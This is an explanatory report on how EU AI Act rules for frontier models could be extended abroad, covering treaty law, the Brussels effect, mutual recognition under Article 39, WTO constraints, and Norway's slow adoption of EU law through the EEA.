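# Extending AI safety rules to other countries through bilateral agreements

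## How one jurisdiction's rules come to bind another

A government can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in its own territory, but it cannot make another government adopt its rules. The European Union has the best-known AI statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, the Act covers companies that place AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are established. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are American, and they do much of their work in the United States, where EU officials have no authority.

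A state or bloc that wants its rules to apply elsewhere (the regulating jurisdiction) can make an agreement with a partner state to apply the same or equivalent rules there. Governments have done this for decades with aircraft, personal data, bank accounts and nuclear fuel.

### Consent and territory

Treaties bind only the states that accept them. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 sets a stricter test for obligations: the outside state has to accept them expressly and in writing. France and Japan could sign a treaty about American AI laboratories tomorrow, and the United States would owe nothing under it. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. (The Convention formally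 covers treaties between states, and the EU is not a state. Article 3 leaves the legal force of the EU's agreements untouched, and the Convention's rules still apply to them wherever they are also general international law.)

A jurisdiction can regulate some conduct abroad through its own legislation, without a treaty. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) distinguishes the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a sufficient connection to that conduct. States often claim such a connection under the "effects principle", on the grounds that the conduct has substantial effects on their own territory. Both the United States and the EU have relied on this principle against foreign firms in competition cases, although states have never settled exactly what it covers.

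A state has less power to enforce its rules abroad than to make rules that apply there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that, unless a rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". So the European Union can impose a duty on a laboratory in California and fine the company that owns it, but it cannot send officials to search the laboratory without US consent.

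States that apply their laws too broadly abroad also meet resistance. Kamminga describes two American attempts that penalised non-American companies, a 1982 embargo on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union and a 1996 law on property that Cuba had expropriated. Other governments protested and passed "blocking statutes", laws meant to stop their own firms from complying, and the United States eventually suspended enforcement. The EU's attempts have had mixed results. Its Court of Justice rejected a challenge by American airlines to the EU's emissions trading scheme in 2011, but in 2019 it held that the EU's "right to be forgotten" did not oblige search engines outside the EU to remove links.

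### Five routes

In practice rules have travelled by five routes, and they differ a good deal in how much they ask of the other government.

The simplest way to extend a rule abroad is to make it a condition of selling into the home market. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 bans imports of fish caught with technology that kills or injures more marine mammals than American standards allow. The ban doesn't require any foreign government's agreement, and a fishing fleet that doesn't want to comply can sell its catch elsewhere.

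A state can adopt another jurisdiction's rules by treaty. Norway, for example, is outside the EU but applies most EU single market law under the Agreement on the European Economic Area.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts conformity assessments (the procedures that show a product meets the legal requirements for sale) carried out by the other side's bodies. Such an agreement doesn't necessarily require either side to change its rules, because a laboratory in one country can test a product against the other country's requirements. Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States rely on each other's findings about aircraft designs in a similar way.

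An equivalence decision is a regulator's finding that another country's rules achieve the same result as its own, even if the text differs. The EU has made such a finding about Japan's protection of personal data, so European companies can send data there without extra safeguards.

Lastly, a state can supply a scarce good in return for safeguards. The United States exports nuclear reactor fuel to countries that accept international inspection of how they use it.

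Treaty adoption and mutual recognition are agreements in the strict sense. Supply in return for safeguards usually rests on an agreement too, though a supplier can also attach conditions to an export licence without one. Market conditions and equivalence decisions are unilateral, so the regulating jurisdiction can make and reverse them alone. Governments still bargain over them. A partner state may rewrite part of its law to win an equivalence decision, and an exporting country will lobby for an exemption or a delay. The legal form matters most when relations worsen, because a regulator can withdraw its own finding far more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

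### Frontier models

The rules discussed here mainly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. The main developers include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Europe has France's Mistral, but Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) put Mistral's models behind their American counterparts and counted no other European contender. China also has capable developers, of which DeepSeek is the best known abroad.

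Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations. Extra duties under the AI Act start at 10^25 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days. Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the threshold is a proxy for capability, on the assumption that the models that take the most compute are the most likely to pose serious risks. The number of operations does not itself measure what the finished model can do.

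In a safety evaluation, testers try to find out whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. The results depend heavily on how the testers worked. Some testers see only the model's answers ("black-box" access), while others can examine its internals ("white-box" access). Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, matters as much as access, because a half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Christoph therefore wants every report to record the model version, the testers' access, their elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. He argues that without agreed methods, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore cannot easily reuse an evaluation written for the EU.

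Harm from these models crosses borders easily. A model running in one country's data centre can serve users anywhere, and a flaw it finds in widely used software affects every country that uses it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and later rules will not remove the copies already downloaded.

A model can also matter to a country where nobody can buy it. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (May 2026) that the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, which the company had released only to selected organisations. OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In both cases, access was at the company's discretion.

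### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that rules can spread without a treaty because companies will carry them abroad themselves. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how EU standards spread without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* summarises the three ways she says rules can spread: agreement between governments, one government's coercion of others through sanctions, and market forces.

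A global company cannot afford to leave the EU, so it meets EU rules there. Because running one version of its product everywhere costs less than running two, customers in Brazil or Texas also get the European version. This is the *de facto* effect. The *de jure* effect follows when foreign governments copy the rules into their own law, sometimes because local companies that already comply with them lobby for it.

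Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The jurisdiction has a consumer market too large and wealthy to abandon.
- It has institutions capable of writing and enforcing detailed rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules target something that cannot move away. Consumers stay put, whereas capital can leave for a laxer country.
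- Production is non-divisible, meaning that companies find it impossible or unprofitable to keep separate versions for separate markets.

She emphasizes non-divisibility most, which can have legal, technical or economic causes. A global merger is legally indivisible because two firms cannot merge in one country and stay apart in another. Data systems can be technically hard to split. Even where a split is feasible, economies of scale may make it a waste of money.

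In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written before the AI Act was adopted, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought this account fitted parts of the Act rather well. A developer who wants both a compliant and a non-compliant product may have to change something fundamental at an early stage ("early forking") and then maintain two technology stacks in parallel. Where that is expensive, they expected companies to sell the compliant version in other countries too. They thought this might also apply to the general-purpose models on which other products are built, but were less definite about it.

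*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI policy organisation GovAI, tracks 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and the EU could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model arrived late in either market.

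These numbers show that access is divisible, since companies can switch a model off for one region. Companies mostly chose not to, as Bradford's theory predicts for a market of that size. The dataset does not show whether anyone outside Europe got a safer model as a result. Developers don't want to train a frontier model twice, so a test of the underlying model probably benefits every market at once. Filters and features added on top are much cheaper to vary by country.

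The political conditions for the Brussels effect look weaker than they did. In an interview in Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), Bradford herself said that "the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us", and pointed to American hostility and doubts inside the EU. She also warned that companies which once applied the strictest standard everywhere may now be punished elsewhere for doing so. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* describes a similar retreat in the regulation of digital platforms, where South Korea, Japan and the UK have narrowed EU-style rules or enforced them lightly, partly under American pressure. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that the AI Act was ever a good candidate for the Brussels effect. He finds the Act procedural and open-ended, and expects regulators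 to borrow selectively from one another while nobody yet knows which rules work.

### What an agreement adds

Even if the Brussels effect works perfectly, a company that follows EU rules in Texas does so by choice and can stop at any time. It doesn't have to report to a Texan regulator, and the EU has no right to check its compliance there. Contracts extend the rules' reach a little. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that a European client may write documentation or monitoring duties into a foreign supplier's contract. Such a clause does not by itself make the supplier subject to every duty in the Act.

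A bilateral agreement can fill gaps left by conditions on market access. The partner state can admit foreign inspectors or inspect on their behalf. It can share test results and incident reports that a company would rather withhold, and its courts can enforce a penalty against a firm with no assets in the regulating jurisdiction. The agreement can also cover companies that never sell in that jurisdiction, including developers that use a powerful model only internally. Conditions on market access don't bind these companies, so covering them may be the agreement's most valuable addition for catastrophic risks.

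A single order from a developer's home government can also make a model unavailable worldwide, a power no foreign regulator can match. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order against Anthropic, and the company complied by disabling two models for all customers worldwide. European politicians called this a "kill switch" aimed at them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* more plausibly describes it as a disputed safety intervention made with the wrong legal tool.

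Bradford observes that a treaty needs political agreement, which is hard to reach even within the EU, and that nobody can guarantee its implementation. She expects the EU to turn to cooperation mainly where the Brussels effect fails to reach markets that matter to EU exporters. Kamath and Teevan, in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, are more enthusiastic about cooperation and urge the EU to develop shared standards with partners such as India, Brazil and Japan. Those partners may well be willing, but most frontier developers are in the United States, whose government is the least inclined to sign.

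### Five questions for every case

The precedents involve very different goods and governments, but the same five questions apply to each. The law of treaties provides default answers to some of these questions, and the parties can replace those defaults with their own answers.

1. What leverage produced consent? Under Article 52 of the United Nations convention, a treaty is void if a state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure, so a partner state that signed for fear of losing a market cannot use Article 52 to escape.
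2. What exactly does each side recognise? It might be a single test result, a certificate, a body of rules or a country's whole system of supervision. The broader the recognition, the more one side has to take on trust.
3. Who checks? The regulating jurisdiction may inspect for itself, rely on the partner state's authorities, or leave the work to a third body.
4. How do the parties update the rules? By default, under Article 39, an amendment needs the agreement of the parties. Some treaties instead impose dynamic alignment, a duty to keep up with the other side's rules as they change.
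5. How does a party leave, and when can the other side suspend it? A state can leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and even then the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 60, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other side to suspend or terminate it.

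## The EU AI Act: what reaches abroad already and what needs an agreement

The AI Act already binds the big American developers because they sell in Europe, whether or not the US government approves. It mostly does not cover models before they reach the European market, or models that never reach it, so the EU would need agreements with other countries to regulate those.

### Which foreign companies the Act covers

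Article 2 binds foreign providers once they place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. A provider is the company that develops the system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether or not the provider charges for it, so a free chatbot counts.

The Act also applies to foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work), including those that sell nothing in Europe, when someone uses the system's output in the EU. A recruitment agency in India that uses AI to rank candidates for a Dutch employer probably falls under this clause, even if nobody has sold the software in the Netherlands.

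The clause on output mentions AI systems but not models. In the Act, a model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks CVs. The special duties for frontier developers apply to models, so an American laboratory that keeps a model to itself does not obviously have those duties just because some of the model's output ends up in Europe.

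Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts foreign authorities that use AI under a law enforcement or judicial cooperation agreement with the EU or a member state, as long as their country provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. So the Act already offers foreign governments one small exemption in exchange for safeguards, although it has little to do with frontier models.

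### What a foreign developer owes

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the rule in *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative holds the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The rule gives the EU a contact on its territory, but not an engineer who can open the model's files or necessarily any assets worth seizing.

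Developers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations under Article 55. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, they must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission's examples of these risks include biological and chemical attacks, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

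The 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can update the number, accept a developer's argument that its model is not among the most advanced, or designate a model that falls below it. A treaty that copied the number without these powers would go out of date quickly.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. According to Christoph, developers of the largest models write a Safety and Security Framework, evaluate each model before release and submit a Model Report. They also report incidents, with shorter deadlines for more severe ones. The Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it has the same legal duties but must prove compliance some other way.

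The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91*, it can request documents and information, and each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the board of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model's source code or access through an API, a connection that lets outside software query the model. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

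These powers avoid much of the territorial problem. The AI Office can test a model in California from Brussels if the developer grants access, and the threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to do so. But remote testers see only the model the developer shows them. They cannot easily tell whether the company is running a more capable version internally, how much compute went into training, or how well the company guards the building where it stores the model. To check these things, they need either a very cooperative developer or someone with authority on site.

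The Commission has started with a mild step, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, according to a report in the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The EU could build part of that capacity at home, but it would need American help to check a data centre in Texas.

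### Research, testing and internal use

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until someone places the model on the market or puts the system into service. Other EU law still applies to this work, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they are developed specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that purpose alone. This exemption does not end at release. An ordinary commercial model does not qualify because it has other purposes. A model that a laboratory builds purely to do AI research is a harder case, because the article does not settle whether a company's research into its own next product counts as scientific. A company would have an interest in arguing that it does.

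Internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it, mostly falls outside the Act for another reason. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system, but only use in the Union. An American company that runs a model for its own staff in San Francisco has neither placed it on the EU market nor put it into service there. Under the Act's recital 97, the duties for models also should not apply to purely internal processes, so long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose internal model helps run a service that it sells in Europe might therefore still have duties, but nobody has tested this.

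The Code of Practice applies somewhat earlier than a model's placement on the market. Its signatories commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at set points during development and a full assessment before release. They also commit to protecting the model from theft before anyone outside the company can use it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. Starting this early seems slightly at odds with Article 2(8). The most likely way to reconcile them is that a developer has obligations only if it brings the model to Europe, but must then show that it managed the risks during development too.

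If a developer trains a model in January, uses it internally until September and then sells it in the EU, the Act's duties start to apply around September, though the Code also covers some of what happened earlier. If the developer keeps the model to itself instead, the duties never apply. A bilateral agreement could close that gap, but the EU would have to ask the other country for rules on internal deployment that it barely imposes at home.

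### Article 39: an agreement about laboratories

The AI Act does provide for agreements with other countries, but for a different purpose. *Article 39*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers notified bodies, the organisations that EU governments authorise to check products before sale. A notified body must normally be established under a member state's law. Under Article 39, a body established in a country outside the EU may do the same work if the Union has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the requirements of Article 31, which include independence and competence, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance".

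*Recital 127*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, explains the idea. It cites the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade and calls on the Commission to actively explore international instruments, in particular mutual recognition agreements. The recital mentions only foreign bodies that meet the Act's own requirements, whereas the article also accepts equivalent ones. The article prevails because recitals explain a law but are not binding.

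Even a successful mutual recognition agreement would extend the EU's rules very little, since it can leave the partner's own law unchanged. A Canadian manufacturer could have a product certified in Toronto for sale in Europe and keep selling a different version at home.

Frontier models face a more basic difficulty, because the definition in Article 3(20), reproduced in an annotated edition of *Article 39*, limits conformity assessment to the requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI safety components in regulated products. Even among high-risk systems, many are never assessed by a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures in detail. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital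 Omnibus on AI, narrows the scope further.

| What goes on sale | Who checks it first under the AI Act | Could a foreign body do it under Article 39? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to; otherwise a notified body | Yes, where a notified body is involved |
| Systems for education, employment, law enforcement and other listed uses | The provider | No |
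| AI safety components in products such as medical devices, machinery and toys | Often a notified body, depending on the product's own law | Yes, where a notified body is involved |
| AI safety components in vehicles and some other products | Nobody, at present | No |
| High-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment | The Commission | Not unless the Commission delegates the work |
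| General-purpose AI models | The developer tests its own model; the Commission can evaluate it | No |

The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. If OpenAI built a biometric system on one of its models and that system needed an outside assessment, the Commission would normally be responsible for the assessment. A laboratory abroad could not then act as the notified body, even though Article 39 seems to cover exactly this kind of product.

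No Article 39 agreement appears to exist yet. A 2023 European Commission survey document listed mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, all older than the AI Act. The Swiss agreement is the best documented, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) stated that the agreement did not cover the Act's requirements. Governments are in no hurry to conclude Article 39 agreements, since the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

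Two other provisions of the Act offer a better starting point for frontier models, though neither makes a partner country apply EU rules. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. The AI Office could then, where necessary, pass a Model Report to a counterpart in Canada or Japan. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it could try to draw on specialists from a partner's AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models).

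### How the EU would conclude a frontier AI agreement

An agreement that did bind the partner would need its own negotiation. The procedure is in Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations to the Council, where ministers from the member states sit.
2. The Council authorises the talks and can set directives for them. Together these make up the negotiating mandate.
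3. The Commission, or whoever else the Council has named as negotiator, conducts the talks. Parliament is entitled to full information at every stage.
4. The Council authorises signature, and can let the agreement apply provisionally.
5. Parliament gives or refuses its consent. It cannot amend the text.
6. The Council concludes the agreement.

Only certain kinds of agreement need the European Parliament's consent. They include agreements in fields where Parliament and the Council legislate together by the ordinary procedure, as they did for the AI Act, so a binding agreement on frontier AI would almost certainly need it. The EU's latest package with Switzerland is now at this stage. MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) lists Parliament's consent and then the Council's approval as the remaining steps on the EU side.

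The negotiators would also have to choose a legal basis. Article 207 covers trade policy, where only the EU can act and the Council usually decides by qualified majority (55% of member states with 65% of the population). It suits an agreement meant mainly to ease trade, such as one on certificates for medical devices. It fits less well for an agreement meant mainly to stop dangerous models from causing harm, which would probably rest on Article 114, the internal market power behind the AI Act. The EU can conclude such an agreement without its member states as parties if the agreement might affect common rules it has already adopted.

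National security could complicate this arrangement, because Article 2 of the AI Act leaves member states' powers in that area untouched. A serious evaluation of whether a model can help build weapons may well involve secret information. If the agreement included intelligence sharing or tests on classified systems, member states could insist on becoming parties themselves. Each would then have to ratify it, and a single parliament could delay it for years.

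A member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court objects, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties change it or the EU changes its treaties. In 2017 the Court objected to a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of it violated fundamental rights, and the EU had to renegotiate. Incident reports about AI models may contain users' conversations, so an agreement to share them could easily raise the same problem.

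Article 218 allows an existing agreement to be changed or suspended fairly quickly. The Council can authorise the negotiator to approve changes through a simplified procedure, which would suit a technical annex on evaluation methods. It can also suspend the agreement on a proposal from the Commission, without a vote in Parliament. A non-binding arrangement between the AI Office and a foreign institute would be even quicker, but in 2016 the Court held that the Commission had needed the Council's approval before signing a non-binding text with Switzerland.

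For now the EU is seeking a global AI pact, which would be wider than a bilateral deal. According to Uuk's summary of a November 2026 Financial Times report, the EU was renewing its push for the pact in the hope that the American midterm elections had weakened President Trump's opposition. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as the forums for pursuing it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with Congress but expected them to take time.

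### What trade law requires

WTO rules limit how far the EU can favour one partner over another, and they differ for goods and services. A surgical robot containing AI is a good, while a model that European customers use over the internet from an American data centre is most naturally classed as a service. However, WTO members have never fully settled how to classify digital products.

For goods, Article 6 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept the results of each other's conformity assessments whenever possible, even if their procedures differ. The importing country must first be satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to its own, and the two countries may need to consult on whether the foreign assessment bodies are competent. The article encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements but does not require them to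 conclude any. The EU could therefore decline an agreement with a country whose laboratories it does not trust.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) governs remote access to a model. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article II, a member must treat services from any other member no less favourably than like services from any other country. Article VII allows a member to recognise, by agreement or on its own initiative, licences, certificates or requirements met in particular countries. It must then give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate entry or a comparable deal. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade.

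If the EU agreed with Canada to accept Canadian evaluations, models tested in Canada could reach European customers sooner. India would not automatically get the same treatment, but it could demand a fair chance to show that its own evaluations were as good, and the EU would need published criteria for judging them. Article VII also requires a member to announce such negotiations early enough for others to express an interest before the talks become substantive.

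Article VII concerns the licensing and certification of service suppliers, while a safety evaluation concerns a model. A country left out of the deal might therefore argue that Article VII does not protect the deal and that the most-favoured-nation rule applies in full. The EU could answer that models with and without a verified evaluation are not "like" services, or invoke the exceptions for protecting life and essential security. That defence would be much stronger if the EU's conditions depended on the quality of the testing rather than the developer's nationality. The safest design is an agreement open to any country that can meet its terms.

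### Christoph's alternative: paperwork that travels

All this is slow compared with the pace of new model releases. Christoph argued in February 2026 that the EU should rely less on other governments adopting its law and more on making its compliance documents easy to reuse. If one package satisfies regulators in the EU, Japan and Australia, a developer has little reason to prepare three, and the EU's expectations spread because following them is the easiest option.

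He treats the duties on frontier developers as a pipeline. Evaluations produce claims about risk, documents put those claims in a form others can use, and incident reports show which claims were wrong, so testers can improve the next evaluation. But qualified evaluators are scarce, evaluation methods change faster than formal standards, and the criteria for a serious incident remain partly undefined. He wanted the AI Office to publish a common template for evaluation summaries before enforcement began in August 2026. He also proposed a light accreditation scheme that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

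Countries that import AI have good reason to want common reporting formats. Canada or Singapore would struggle to build a complete testing regime for a handful of American models, and could save a lot of work by reading a report written for the AI Office. Testers could share a format and still use different tests. Christoph wants diverse methods because one tester may catch what another misses, and asks only that testers report their results in the same way.

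He is less persuasive about the developers' motives. A company that spends billions of dollars on computers can afford to write five reports, so the saving matters more to small developers and independent evaluators than to the firms with the riskiest models. Those firms have stronger reasons to share or withhold a report, such as trade secrets, legal liability and the embarrassment of a bad result. A regulator in Canberra would also see a report only if the developer volunteered it, Australian law required it, or the AI Office passed it on under a confidentiality arrangement.

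A common template would also make it as easy to send inaccurate claims abroad as accurate ones. As long as the EU depends on developers' own declarations, a foreign regulator that accepts the paperwork depends on them too. Christoph's proposal for accredited outside evaluators would help, provided the evaluators get enough access to the model.

Christoph concedes that countries with their own industrial ambitions may prefer domestic frameworks even at a higher cost. This concession is large because the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers. His method works best in countries that mainly buy AI, whose governments have the least power over how developers build it.

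Portable documents and formal adoption are also more compatible than he suggests. Japan could pass a short law requiring any developer that files a Model Report in Brussels to file the same report in Tokyo, with a penalty for false statements. This would burden developers very little, and Japan would not need a treaty with the EU. The law would still not cover a model never released in Europe, because there would be no report to copy.

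## Norway and Switzerland: neighbours that take on EU rules by treaty

Norway, like Iceland and Liechtenstein, applies most EU single market law without being an EU member. Switzerland applies parts of it, one sector at a time. Few other non-members have gone as far, and both arrangements are old enough to have run into serious trouble. Neither Norway nor Switzerland had made the AI Act part of its own law by early November 2026. Norway intends to, while Switzerland has chosen a different approach.

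### How an EU act reaches Norway

The Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA) has been in force since 1994. It links the EU and its member states with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to a small trade bloc called the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). The treaty is multilateral, but in practice it works rather like a bilateral one, because the three countries must agree on a common position before they decide anything with the EU.

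New EU laws do not apply in the three countries automatically. The Data Governance Act, an EU regulation on sharing and reusing data, took the usual route:

1. **Drafting.** The European Commission consults experts from the three countries while it prepares a proposal, and their governments can send joint comments. They have no vote. The EU adopted the Data Governance Act in May 2022.
2. **Screening.** Officials in the three countries work out whether the act falls under the EEA Agreement and what they need to adapt. An act may, for instance, give powers to an EU body that has no authority in Norway.
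3. **Joint decision.** The EEA Joint Committee, where the three countries sit with the EU, adds the act to the agreement by consensus. It did so for the Data Governance Act in December 2025, more than two years after the act began to apply in the EU.
4. **Constitutional approval.** Some decisions need a parliament's consent in one or more of the three countries. The agreement allows six months for this. After that the decision applies provisionally, unless a country gives notice that it cannot.
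5. **National law.** A regulation has to enter national law as it stands, whereas a directive leaves each country to choose the form. In Liechtenstein a regulation applies directly once the joint decision is in force. Norway and Iceland have to write it into their own legislation.

So the Data Governance Act needed about three and a half years to get from adoption in Brussels to the joint decision.

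The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 acts waiting on 8 April 2026. For 214 of them, the EU compliance date had passed less than six months before. The other 381 had been waiting longer. In addition, 26 joint decisions had passed the six-month limit for constitutional approval, up from 19 the previous October.

The backlog is shrinking slowly, from 615 acts in October 2025 to 556 by June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026). The Joint Committee incorporated 388 acts into the EEA Agreement in the six months to mid-May, but the EU keeps producing new ones. The ministry accepts that a country outside the EU will always have some backlog.

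The total is a poor guide to how long an important law will take, because most of the acts are minor. Those at the June meeting mostly concerned food and animal feed, as usual. Laws that divide the public can wait far longer. The Joint Committee still lists a 2003 EU regulation on genetically modified food and a group of energy laws among its unfinished business. Norway's governing coalition broke up in January 2025 when the Centre Party left rather than accept three other energy acts. The Joint Committee added those three to the EEA Agreement in July.

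Norway can refuse an act, and because the three countries decide together, its refusal also keeps the act out of the agreement for Iceland and Liechtenstein. If the two sides cannot find a solution within the treaty's deadlines, the part of the agreement that the act affects is provisionally suspended unless the Joint Committee decides otherwise. Norwegian companies could then lose market access in the whole area concerned. In practice, the EU has tolerated more than twenty years of delay over genetically modified food, so a government that delays can expect the EU to be patient.

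### A separate supervisor and court

Inside the EU, the Commission checks whether governments apply EU law, and the Court of Justice makes the final ruling. Norway would have found it hard to accept supervision by institutions in which it has no seat, and the EU did not want to rely on Norway to supervise itself.

The EEA countries therefore created the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) in Brussels and the EFTA Court in Luxembourg. ESA can investigate any of the three governments and take it to the EFTA Court, whose judgments in such cases bind the government. National courts can also ask the EFTA Court how to interpret EEA law, but its answers are only advisory. To keep EEA law consistent with EU law, the EFTA Court follows relevant EU rulings from before the agreement was signed in 1992 and takes due account of later ones.

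This "two-pillar" model gives the partner states a supervisor that is independent of their governments but does not belong to the EU. It works well for checking governments, but less well when an EU body has power over individual companies, because that power does not extend to companies in the partner states. In financial supervision, the parties worked around this by having an EU agency draft the decision about a Norwegian firm and ESA adopt it in its own name. The EU agency does most of the substantive work, but a Norwegian bank receives the order from an institution that its own country helped to set up.

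### The AI Act in Norway

The EU marked the AI Act as relevant to the EEA when it adopted the law in 2024, and in June 2025 the Norwegian government published a draft law that would apply the Act in Norway. But the EEA Joint Committee did not include the Act among the important decisions it listed in May 2026. When the Act's transparency duties began to apply in the EU that August, Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), a report from the Norwegian news agency NTB, described Norway and the EEA as still far behind.

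Norway was still behind in the autumn. In *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, Teige (2026) explains that the government opened a consultation on the Digital Omnibus amendments on 30 October. Norwegians were commenting on changes to a law that their country had not yet adopted, and the consultation did not change any Norwegian rules. In the Digi.no opinion piece *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026), an executive at an AI governance company expects the Norwegian law in 2027. That is weak evidence for a date, but nothing in the official timetable suggests a much earlier one.

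Because of the delay, Norway lacks the EU's ban on most uses of AI to read employees' emotions, which has applied in the EU since February 2025. In October 2026, *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) still described the ban as coming soon to Norway, with exceptions. Norwegian data protection and employment law already restrict much of this use.

Norway can also pass its own laws before it has to adopt the EU's. Its parliament banned people from using AI to create or spread sexual images of others without their consent. Mirell Høyer-Berntsen, the member of parliament behind the proposal, said that Norway could not wait for EU rules that were taking too long, the Polish radio station RMF24 reported in *Norwedzy mówią "dość" krzywdzącym treściom AI. Jest nowe prawo*.

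It is less clear who would supervise the developer of a general-purpose model. Norway's communications authority, Nkom, is the likely contact for most companies. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian who helps write the European AI standards assumes that firms will answer to Nkom. But Nkom would have the same role as a national regulator in France or Germany, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

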